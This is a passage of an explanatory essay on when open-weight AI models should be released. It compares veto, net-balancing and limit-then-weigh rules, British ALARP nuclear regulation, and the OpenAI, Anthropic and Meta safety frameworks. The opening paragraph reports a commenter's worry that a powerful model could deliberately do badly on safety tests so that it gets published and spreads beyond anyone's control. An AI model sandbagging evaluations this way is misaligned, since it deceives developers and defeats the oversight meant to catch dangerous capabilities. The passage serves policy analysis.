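Commenters on Greenblatt's post gave several reasons the direction might be wrong. One argued that Covid-19 seemed to make societies more reactive and worse at thinking, and that a wave of bioterrorism could do the same just when governments had to make crucial decisions about AI. The same commenter worried about countries such as North Korea, which probably couldn't train a leading model from scratch but might be able to retrain a published one for dangerous purposes. Another feared that a powerful model could deliberately do badly in safety tests so that its developer would publish it, allowing it to spread beyond anyone's control.

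Supporters of a veto will also be troubled that if publication reduced expected deaths from AI by just 1%, Greenblatt's figures would justify more than 16 million deaths from bioterrorism. A supporter of net balancing can answer that preventing those deaths from AI would save just as many people, and that ignoring the effect because nobody can measure it amounts to treating it as zero. But the developer would be accepting deaths that experts can at least roughly estimate in exchange for a benefit that may not exist.

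### Whether researchers need the largest models

Much of the benefit Greenblatt expects comes from safety research, but one commenter thought he had overestimated that benefit. The commenter wrote that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models, V3 and R1, and mostly worked with much smaller ones, such as an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1.

If that is right, developers could publish small models, keep the large ones behind an API, and preserve most of the research benefit. Small models will probably become able to help bioterrorists later than large ones. The commenter argued that filtering virology out of small models' training data also has less of a downside, because customers who care about biology would use the larger models anyway.

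Greenblatt agreed that the research benefit was very uncertain and saw a substantial chance that further open models would hardly matter. But he replied that researchers did use Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model and that he expected them to move to somewhat larger ones, which could come close to the best models available. He had acknowledged in the post that open weights would be much less valuable if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their models. Anyone who accepts his reasoning would therefore need to compare publication with the best form of restricted access, as well as with an ordinary commercial API.

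Another commenter doubted the harms, arguing that real terrorists rarely try to do as much damage as possible, even though the security writer Bruce Schneier's contest for film-style terrorist plots produced many ideas for doing great damage cheaply. Greenblatt accepted that the shortage of competent bioterrorists greatly reduces the risk. He replied that his probabilities were low enough that a few moderately competent attempts would account for them, and that a widely reported attack could inspire imitators.

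### Limits on Greenblatt's conclusion

Greenblatt does not advocate publishing such a model. Publication would impose "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a future risk, and he thinks campaigners have better uses for their time. He would also consider it a unilateral and aggressive act by an AI company, at least unless an impartial and legitimate third party, such as a representative citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

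He also thinks people who worry mainly about takeover should press companies to keep their existing safety commitments and be honest about what their models can do, rather than campaign against publication at this level of capability. He could accept a company weakening a commitment on biological weapons only if it made a clear public case that discussed the real downsides.

He thinks some precautions are worthwhile whether or not a developer publishes its model. Removing virology from the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third, although terrorists could put the material back through fine-tuning. If 100,000 deaths a year were expected, that would save 50,000 to 67,000 lives a year. Companies that make synthetic DNA could remove most of the risk at this level of capability by screening customers and orders better. He considers it unacceptable for a company to publish a model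 without testing it properly and making a serious effort to reduce the danger.

He expects open weights to become harmful once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. He is less certain about models that can speed up the development of new biological weapons, but thinks releasing their weights would probably be harmful too. He also opposes releases that would reveal important technical advances to rival developers.

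Greenblatt was writing about the models of 2025, and his conclusion may not hold for those of 2026. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that by August 2026, Anthropic was producing 80% of its code with its own AI tool and OpenAI had used a model to cut its serving costs by 20%. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had designed a chip. These examples show AI doing the kind of work that Greenblatt said would change his mind, but they don't measure how fast algorithms are improving, so they don't prove that an open model has crossed his limit.

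### The industry letter of July 2026

Kimi K3 also prompted a broader defence of open weights. It nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On 24 July, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed later, and by 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories.

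The signatories argue that open weights let hospitals, universities and small businesses build on advanced models without training their own. Competition then lowers prices, and customers can keep control of their data without depending on one supplier. The signatories also favor open weights on safety grounds, because closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. If attackers have advanced AI, defenders need comparable models, and more people examining a model should find and fix more of its weaknesses.

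The letter acknowledges "real and distinct risks", including that developers lose control of published weights and can hardly trace modified copies. But it doesn't estimate those risks or the benefits, and it names no capability that would make a model too dangerous to publish. It argues against banning open weights as a category, so someone could agree with all of it and still oppose publishing a particular model.

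The argument about defenders also mainly concerns cybersecurity, where more people looking for flaws can lead to more repairs. The signatories do not discuss biological weapons, which are the main harm in Greenblatt's calculation and Amodei's reason for doubting that broad access necessarily favours defenders. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models, as Anthropic has in hosted ones. Commey notes that a company can profit from an open release by making its model an industry standard, while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

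The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a model, whereas the red-lines campaigners would put it on the developer. Waiting for proof of harm is riskier with open weights than with a hosted model, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

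## The case for a fixed limit with weighing below it

Supporters of a limit-then-weigh rule would first reject any model that makes a catastrophe much more likely, since net balancing alone can approve one. They would then compare the harms and benefits of the remaining models, because a strict veto can block a model that would prevent more deaths than it causes. Meta's 2025 safety framework combines a limit with weighing, but the best-known example is a much older one from British industrial safety.

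### Two limits in British nuclear regulation

The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires British employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually describe this duty as keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In 1988 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, published a framework for applying ALARP to nuclear power, and it revised the framework in 1992. HSE noted that by then regulators were increasingly using the same approach for other major industrial risks, though not always with the same limits.

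The framework divides risk into three regions. Its figures come from the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft of its guidance for inspectors.

| Region | Yearly risk of death, member of the public | Yearly risk of death, worker |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between the two limits | Between the two limits |
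| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

In the middle region, the operator can skip a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Below one in a million, inspectors check that the estimate is credible and then stop asking for improvements, because their time is better spent elsewhere. ONR also has separate limits for accidents that kill 100 or more people. The upper limit is 1 in 100,000 a year, so a site can be safe enough for each individual neighbour and still fail because an accident of that size is too likely.

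For existing plants, the limit above which risk is "unacceptable" works more like a strong presumption than an absolute veto. An old plant may exceed the limit because its builders followed earlier standards. ONR can let it keep running if the operator shows that nothing reasonably practicable would reduce the risk in the short term and has a plan to bring it down as soon as possible. Otherwise, inspectors should consider shutting the plant down.

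ALARP also leaves out part of what a limit-then-weigh rule requires. It compares the cost of one more safety measure with the risk that measure would remove, but it doesn't settle whether the plant is worth having. According to the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ONR cannot currently consider the wider social benefits of nuclear power. The government plans to change the law so that ONR can consider national security, climate and economic growth. Someone applying a limit-then-weigh rule to an AI model has to judge both whether another safety measure is worth its cost and whether the model's benefits justify its remaining risk.

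### From a risk limit to a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues studied how nuclear power, aviation, shipping and other industries set such limits, and worked out how AI developers could do the same. A developer or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's capability to the harm that might follow. Finally, it sets the capability threshold at the level where the risk would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards.

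Suppose a regulator will accept at most an extra 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a mass-casualty attack, and ten people a year make a serious attempt. An AI model could then raise each attacker's chance of success by at most about 1 in 10,000 without exceeding that limit. If only one person a year tried, the same limit would allow an increase of 1 in 1,000. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds focused mostly on whether a capability could cause great harm and less on how likely that harm was, which can make a threshold too strict.

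Starting from risk also makes it easier to treat different domains alike. If a regulator measures both biological and cyber risk in expected deaths, it can set the same limit for each. If it instead chooses a capability threshold for each domain separately, it might unintentionally allow far more risk in one than in the other.

Koessler and colleagues nevertheless say that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. A company that crosses one might have to run more tests, or notify its board or a regulator with the power to veto the release. A company might also find that one of its capability thresholds permits too much risk and keep it anyway, because the capability is very beneficial or because the company has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. They would give risk thresholds more weight as the estimates improve.

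This flexibility brings back net balancing if it lets a company keep a threshold that permits too much risk because the benefits are large. Koessler and colleagues reduce the problem by telling companies to rely primarily on capability thresholds, but they allow that those, too, may only inform a decision. Their paper therefore gives clearer support for setting limits in advance than for making them binding.

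### Three trade-offs in setting the limit

Whoever sets a limit has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits. Maritime regulators based their answer on aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They used company revenue to estimate how much benefit society gets from flying for each death it accepts, then applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this method would work for AI, since a fundamental scientific advance may never appear in anyone's revenue. It would work even less well for open weights, which people can download without paying.

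Official guidance often tells regulators to ignore benefits once a risk is above the unacceptable level. Koessler and colleagues think this holds only when applying a limit. "When the threshold is *defined*, benefits should always be taken into account," they write. A regulator that expects AI to be very valuable can set a looser limit for every model, but then makes no exceptions for individual models above it. Below the limit, the developer still weighs each model's benefits separately.

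A regulator with a single limit can loosen it when safeguards are expensive. With two limits, as in ALARP, cost doesn't affect the upper limit, but it determines how much further an operator must reduce risk below it.

The remaining trade-off is that a stricter limit stops more dangerous models but also blocks more safe ones. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger safety margin when the harm is severe and irreversible, which is a reason to set a stricter limit for open weights than for hosted access.

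Some regulators are also more cautious about large accidents than the expected number of deaths would justify. The Dutch nuclear limit on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people is:

P = 10⁻⁵ / N²

The probability of an accident that kills 10 people must not exceed 1 in 100,000 a year. The limit is 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be a hundred times less likely, whereas a regulator who cared only about expected deaths would require it to be ten times less likely.

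A regulator must also decide how much each limit covers. US authorities once set three separate limits for rocket launches, each 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is roughly the same total. Koessler and colleagues conclude that limits on narrower categories should be stricter. If an AI regulator divided biological risk into five domains and gave each the limit that had covered them all, it would permit up to five times as much harm.

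### Adding Model C

The limit of $30 billion a year in harm in each risk domain blocks Model A from the earlier example. Model B stays within the limit but does more harm than good. A third model, Model C, has a biological harm of $20 billion a year, a cyber harm of $10 billion and benefits of $60 billion.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest harm in one domain | 40 | 25 | 20 |
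| Total harm | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| Benefits | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Within the limit of 30? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Benefits minus harms | Not considered | −10 | +30 |
| Verdict | Block | Block | Release |

Model C would also pass under a veto rule or net balancing. The same is true of every model that passes a limit-then-weigh rule, provided the limits and estimates are the same. The combined rule is therefore never more permissive than either of the others. Its drawback is that it blocks some good models, such as Model A if the estimates are right.

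ALARP might require more of Model C's developer than net balancing would. Suppose a safeguard costing 8 would reduce the model's biological harm by 5. Under net balancing, the developer would skip it because the total would fall from +30 to +27. A British inspector applying ALARP might insist on it, since a cost of 8 isn't obviously out of all proportion to a gain of 5.

### A line to defend and benefits to estimate

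Critics of the veto can object that a limit-then-weigh rule still needs a limit that someone can defend. Precedents from other industries vary too widely to settle what that limit should be. A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere, and few have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis.

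Weighing below the limit requires an estimate of benefits, but Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic impact of open weights. They had to rely on related research, such as an estimate that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2% of national GDP worldwide. That figure covers a whole category of software built up over decades, so it doesn't help a regulator decide whether Model C's benefits are 60 or 20, and at 20 the model should fail.

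People can also disagree about what the weighing requires. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), an independent review of British regulation, heard that uncertainty over the words "reasonably practicable" encouraged excessive caution and added cost and delay. For example, ONR's guidance led to a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites. The average person in the UK receives 130 times that dose, 2.6 millisieverts a year, from all sources. The UK government says this has led regulators to impose expensive upgrades with no health benefit, although it also wants nuclear plants built faster.

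Even the legal test is in dispute. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a court called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on statutory wording that asks employers only to do what is reasonably practicable. The taskforce wanted a proportionality test instead. The government has promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law and asked an expert panel to clarify what counts as tolerable risk in the nuclear sector. The clarified risk definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September 2026, according to *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026).

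The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed dropping its version of the rule, a 50-year-old duty to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*). Companies would still have to keep exposure within the stated limits but would no longer have to reduce it further where possible. One radiation health physicist told Brumfiel that the duty was a fair idea but in practice forced companies into ever stricter precautions. In both countries, critics mainly object to what operators must do below the limit, not to having a limit.

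Supporters can reply that the two stages catch different mistakes. If Model A's true benefits were 30 instead of 120, it would do more harm than good. A regulator using only net balancing would approve it because of the inflated figure, but the limit would still stop it. If the regulator carelessly set the limit at 60, a model with a biological harm of 50 and benefits of 40 would fall below the limit but fail the weighing. Koessler and colleagues make a similar argument for using risk thresholds alongside capability thresholds, since a direct estimate of risk can help when a capability threshold is set at the wrong level or out of date.

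How much a second stage helps depends on whether its mistakes are independent of the first's. If each stage misses 20% of the models that a developer ought to withhold, and the errors are independent, only 4% get past both. But a second stage also blocks more of the models that should be released. If each stage wrongly blocks 10% of those, again independently, the two together block 19%.

Both stages use the same estimate of harm, so an error in it affects both. If testers put Model A's biological harm at 15 instead of 40, the model passes the limit and then scores +95 in the weighing. Under ONR's guidance, inspectors may concentrate on what could happen rather than how likely it is when a hazard is high or they know little about the risk. An AI regulator could partly address the problem in a similar way, by basing the limit on what a model can do and using estimates of risk only for the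 weighing. A bad guess about how many terrorists exist would then affect only the second stage, though a faulty capability test could still distort both.

### Tiers of access for open weights

The duty to keep reducing risk depends on someone remaining in control. A nuclear operator can fit new equipment for as long as the plant runs, and its licence requires periodic safety reviews. A developer that publishes weights gives up that control, so it has to finish reducing the risk before publishing.

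Özcan and colleagues propose matching a model's level of access to the evidence of its safety. They completed the proposal in July 2025 and posted it as a preprint in February 2026. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded defined safety thresholds but offered a clear scientific benefit, the developer could let only credentialed researchers download it, on condition that they kept it secure. UK Biobank already shares sensitive health data in a similar way. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights. If no form of release was safe, the developer would withhold the model.

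Restricted access could recover some of the net benefit lost under a fixed limit. Suppose that limiting Model A to vetted researchers cut its biological harm from 40 to 15, its cyber harm from 10 to 5 and its benefits from 120 to 70. The model would then pass the limit, and society would recover 50 of the 70 points of net benefit that it loses if the developer withholds the model completely.

These figures hold only if nobody leaks the model. One careless or dishonest researcher could turn a restricted download into an irreversible public release. A sandbox avoids this because the developer keeps the weights, but it may be less useful to researchers who need to retrain the model or study its internals. Both arrangements also need ongoing funding and staff, which Özcan and colleagues think developers committed to openness should be prepared to provide.

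They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access, although better ways of tracing copies might eventually allow wider release. They don't set thresholds, but want government AI safety institutes to develop them with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. Until thresholds exist, developers will have to decide for themselves which tier a model belongs in.

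## What developers' safety frameworks say and how they have changed

Many AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Each framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

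Companies revise these documents often, and not all in the same direction. OpenAI has used a conditional veto since 2023, although its test for lifting the veto has become less precise. Anthropic had a conditional veto until February 2026, when it largely replaced the veto with a judgment about whether its models' benefits justify their risks. Meta began by weighing benefits and has moved closer to a conditional veto.

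### OpenAI's conditional veto

OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The company scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in four risk domains: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model scored medium on weapons if it helped existing experts create a known threat. It scored high if it gave that help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course.

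OpenAI scored models before and after adding safeguards. It would deploy a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or below, and would continue developing one only if that score was high or below. OpenAI used the model's worst score across all domains, so one high score after safeguards blocked deployment even if the model scored low in every other domain. It chose this rule because capabilities may improve at different rates in different domains.

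A model with four medium scores could still be released. OpenAI acknowledged that the domains were likely to interact, but it had no rule for adding up their scores. Like the invented Model B, a model could therefore pass in every domain and still be dangerous overall.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the low and medium levels because the company had not used them when applying the framework. OpenAI may now deploy a model with a high capability if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

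OpenAI's 2023 rule already let the company release a dangerous model once safeguards had brought its score down to medium. The main change is in how the company decides whether the safeguards are good enough. In 2023, it promised to repeat its evaluations with the safeguards in place and get a medium score. Since 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group has judged whether the safeguards are sufficient. The group considers the model's capabilities, the likely threats, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation.

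An outsider could, in principle, have checked OpenAI's old rule more easily. The difference may be smaller in practice, because OpenAI called its 2023 levels speculative and its leadership already made the final decision, subject to the board.

OpenAI is stricter about critical capabilities, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. It says it will halt further development of a model with such a capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI wrote this rule, it had not specified any, so at the time the rule worked almost like an absolute veto.

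The 2025 version also changed which harms can block a release. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Gradual harms such as discrimination and job losses, which Raman and colleagues include among their eight domains, would not qualify. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and put nuclear and radiological weapons on a list for further research.

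OpenAI's biological threshold measures the help a model gives a novice against the tools available in 2021 rather than against the latest models. This avoids the slippery slope that Raman and colleagues warned about.

In 2026, OpenAI added a third document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It still uses the Preparedness Framework alongside it. The newer document covers smaller disasters, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in losses. It also covers persuasion again, under the name "harmful manipulation", but OpenAI has not yet set risk levels for it and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

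OpenAI's release rule is again a conditional veto. The company won't deploy a model whose residual risk is above an acceptable level unless additional safeguards reduce it. As a safety margin, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. But its rule for accepting risk includes no figure for the acceptable level, so outsiders can't tell how much risk OpenAI is willing to take.

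None of the three documents counts benefits as a reason to exceed the limit. Benefits may influence which safeguards OpenAI picks. In both versions of the Preparedness Framework, the company asks its advisory group to recommend measures that reduce the risk with as little disruption as possible.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version before the company rewrote its framework. It matched each capability threshold with required safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model with that ability needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. One set had to prevent misuse, and another had to stop criminals, terrorists and most other attackers from stealing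 the model's weights.

If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was well below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. This put the burden of proof on the developer, as the red-lines campaigners recommend, but only for the few capabilities on Anthropic's list.

If the required safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same level of protection, such as blocking some answers or switching users to a weaker model for one subject. If that didn't work, it would withdraw the model until it could meet the standard. If it couldn't protect the weights from theft, it would delete them. It would also pause the training of any equally capable or stronger model until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need to withdraw a model or delete weights.

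Under this policy, a model's benefits could not excuse missing safeguards. Anthropic had already considered benefits when it set the standards, which is when Koessler and colleagues say they should be considered. Benefits also affected which capabilities got a threshold. Anthropic set one for weapons partly because it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve by as much. It set none for cyberattacks, partly because defenders might be able to use the same skills, but it kept that risk under review.

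Anthropic had already made parts of the policy more flexible. The original version called for a sixfold safety margin between the models Anthropic tested and the dangerous level, measured in the computing power and efficiency behind a model. In October 2024, the company replaced this with a more general requirement to forecast how much a model might improve before the next round of tests, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise margin. Anthropic (2026) also discloses on its page of policy revisions that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin.

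### Anthropic's move towards net balancing

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Its new introduction uses the language of net balancing, describing the policy as the company's way of trying to ensure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs" for the world at large.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026), a lightly edited version of the policy, sets out the procedure. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly available models and some internal ones. In it, the company assesses the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, and then the overall risk. It also makes a "risk-benefit determination", explaining whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy,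 make the final decision.

Anthropic no longer names a level of risk that would block a release, apart from some commitments that depend on what rivals do. It still promises minimum safeguards, such as protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. But Williams and Freund point out that it's unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to keep even these promises. The policy is therefore not a limit-then-weigh rule.

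Anthropic can wait until its next Risk Report to formally weigh a new model's risks and benefits. If it deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its last report, it must still publish an explanation of how the new model changes the analysis. Anthropic expects to assess similar models together, so a harmful model could pass as part of a group that does more good than harm.

Anthropic also counts a broad range of benefits. It might find that AI systems like its own create a high risk across the industry, but want to go ahead partly because rivals' models would create much of that risk anyway. It must then describe the benefits of keeping its models available or advancing the technology, including its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. Anthropic's position as a leading developer can therefore count in favour of a release. If the comparison with rivals plays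 a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

Anthropic has revised the policy several more times. Version 3.1 made clear that the company could still pause when the policy didn't require it. Later in April, version 3.2 authorized the trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The May and July revisions changed two of the capability thresholds.

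The first of these concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In April, the threshold was that a model could significantly help a skilled team make a weapon far more destructive than Covid-19. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, lowers the harm required to a level comparable to Covid-19. But it also requires a more capable model, one that can replace the kind of expert of whom only a few hundred exist, so the new threshold isn't clearly stricter or looser.

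The other threshold, for AI that automates AI research, has become harder to cross. In April, AI progress only had to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. It must now also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without such help. If the expected rate is 1 and the fastest past rate is 1.5, a rate of 2.2 would have crossed the old threshold, but the new one requires at least 3. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, so it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools merely stopped progress from slowing down.

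The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. Under version 2.2, Anthropic couldn't deploy a model that crossed one until it had the required safeguards. Under version 3.4, crossing a threshold mainly determines which protections Anthropic plans to use and what it must explain. The stricter standards are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone.

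### The dispute over dropping the pause

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused to improve its safeguards and others carried on, the least careful companies would determine the pace of development. The company that paused would also lose influence and the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

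Williams and Freund report a second argument from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, which gave the company a reason to conclude that its models were still below the threshold. Karnofsky also said that some of the highest security standards were not currently achievable, so promising to meet them could have committed Anthropic to stopping.

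Williams and Freund initially disliked the change. They worried that it made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking an explicit promise to pause would have brought bad publicity and perhaps government intervention. A pause would also have been a convincing warning to others. They doubted that anyone would react as strongly if Anthropic publicly reported that the risk was too high and released the model anyway.

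They also worried that some of the many companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might now weaken their promises without publishing more about their risks in return. Another concern was that Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from the public reports. The policy requires an outside review only under narrow conditions.

Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably after comparing three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, which might leave it behind its rivals. It could keep the promise but use an exception that applied when rivals were less careful, which would encourage it to claim that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more information. They preferred the third option, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.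 They also noted that the company had not weakened any existing safeguards.

Their argument is persuasive if the promise was never credible. But some people had believed it, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. People still disagree about how firm the promise was. The earlier versions contained an exception relating to rivals, but it was in a footnote.

Dropping the pause also leaves companies with an incentive to reach a convenient answer. A company that has to stay below a threshold may understate its model's capabilities. If it instead has to show that benefits exceed risks, it may do the same or overstate the benefits, which are harder for outsiders to check. More candid reports would still help the public, but they don't guarantee better release decisions.

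Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have compromised by making more promises that didn't depend on what rivals did, such as requiring the board to approve any deployment above a certain level of capability. They also argue that a company that sees this as a collective action problem should push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

Anthropic changed its limit after 29 months, before the situation it feared had arisen. This suggests that a veto can fail well before release day if the company bound by it can also rewrite it. A common argument for a veto, that a limit fixed in advance can withstand pressure on release day, does not address this risk.

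### Meta's move in the other direction

Meta's framework is especially important for open weights because the company has published the weights of many of its models. Version 1.1, from 2025, set two limits. The instruction was to "stop development" of a model at the critical risk level and "do not release" for one at the high level. Meta could lift either block if safeguards reduced the risk enough. Below the critical level, Meta also assessed a model's benefits and weighed the risks against them, so the framework was close to a limit-then-weigh rule.

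Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it in 2026, uses the phrases "develop with mitigations" and "deploy with mitigations" instead. A model is high-risk if its deployment could substantially contribute to any one of Meta's threat scenarios, such as a small group of unskilled people learning to carry out complex biological work. It is critical if further development alone could do so, or if the model would make such a scenario possible for the first time and Meta couldn't reduce that risk under its release plan. In each case, Meta may deploy the model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

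The new rule for deployment is similar to the old one because "do not release" was never permanent, though the new phrases sound more permissive. Meta may deploy a critical model with safeguards, even though a model can be critical because no safeguard would work under the existing plan. This makes sense if Meta changes the plan, for example by hosting the model instead of publishing its weights.

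Meta gives more numbers than OpenAI or Anthropic. To test for cyber risk, it starts with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten tries at each. If the model solves at least 75% of the puzzles in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and holds back that deployment until it has completed harder tests. This is a sensitive alarm. A model with only a 13% chance of solving each puzzle on a single try would set it off:

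1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

Meta's example for biological safeguards is much less demanding. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a standard set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical tricks to get around the safeguards. A model could therefore give unsafe answers 60% of the time in the second test and still meet this criterion, although Meta says it may require more when a model or its planned release is riskier. By contrast, Anthropic's version 2.2 required that attackers be "highly unlikely" to get seriously dangerous help consistently. Two companies with conditional vetoes can thus require very different levels of protection before lifting them.

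Benefits now have a smaller role in Meta's process. Staff still list a model's "anticipated benefits" when they start planning it, but benefits aren't among the listed factors that executives consider when they assess the remaining risk and decide on deployment. Cybersecurity is an exception, because Meta promises to study whether a dangerous capability would help defenders or attackers more, and to consider giving defenders special access. Meta also says that its final decisions may consider factors outside the framework, so it could weigh benefits without publishing how.

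Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also included a conditional veto in 2025. If a model reached a "critical capability level" for misuse, Google could make it generally available only after an internal governance body accepted a written case that the safeguards were adequate.

### The rules side by side

| Framework | What blocks release | Is one domain enough? | Can safeguards lift the block? | Where benefits enter |
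|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | A score above medium after safeguards | Yes | Yes, if the score falls to medium | Not in the release decision |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A high capability without sufficient safeguards; a critical capability also halts development | Yes | Yes, but OpenAI had yet to specify safeguards for critical capabilities | Not in the release decision |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Residual risk above an acceptable level | Apparently, since OpenAI reviews each domain separately | Yes | Not in the release decision |
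| Anthropic, up to version 2.2 | Missing safeguards for a threshold that the model has crossed or may have crossed | Yes | Yes | When Anthropic set the standards |
| Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.4 | No fixed level, apart from commitments that depend on rivals | Not automatically | They count towards the overall judgment | In the risk-benefit determination |
| Meta, version 1.1 | High or critical risk | Yes | Yes, if the risk falls far enough | Weighed below the critical level |
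| Meta, version 2 | High or critical risk | Yes, even one threat scenario | Yes, if the risk falls to moderate | In early planning and some cybersecurity decisions |

None of the current rules is an absolute veto. Even OpenAI's halt on critical capabilities would end once the company had specified and implemented suitable safeguards.

### Why the same veto is harsher on open weights

Suppose two companies each train a model that can help novices make a biological weapon. One plans to host its model and the other to publish the weights. Under a conditional veto, both have to wait until safeguards reduce the risk. The first company can build filters, hire people to investigate suspicious accounts, and test the whole system. If that takes three months, the veto delays its release by three months.

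OpenAI lists three ways to show that a model is safe from malicious users: the model reliably refuses harmful requests, monitoring catches misuse in time, or the company gives access only to people it trusts. A company that publishes a model's weights can rely only on refusals, and fine-tuning can undo them.

Anthropic acknowledged this problem in a footnote to version 2.2. Its ASL-3 standard required tests showing that attackers could not consistently get dangerous help, and the company warned that these tests might be "difficult or impossible" to pass if it released the weights. The standard also required Anthropic to quickly find and fix new ways of getting around its safeguards, which it could not do for copies of the model running on other people's computers.

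The requirement to protect weights from theft is an even more direct obstacle to publishing them. A company can't promise to keep a model's weights away from terrorists and criminal hackers and also publish them. Under Anthropic's old policy, publishing the weights of a model above the weapons threshold would have defeated the purpose of the security standard, however well the model refused harmful requests.

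Companies that consider publishing weights also need harder tests. When Meta tests a model's safeguards, it assumes that attackers can retrain an open-weight model but can only send requests to a closed one. It also trains open-weight models further in dangerous subjects to estimate the most that an attacker could get out of them. OpenAI treats a decision to release weights as a possible reason to reassess a model, even one it has already approved for hosted use. The same model can therefore pass the tests for hosted use but fail those for releasing its weights.

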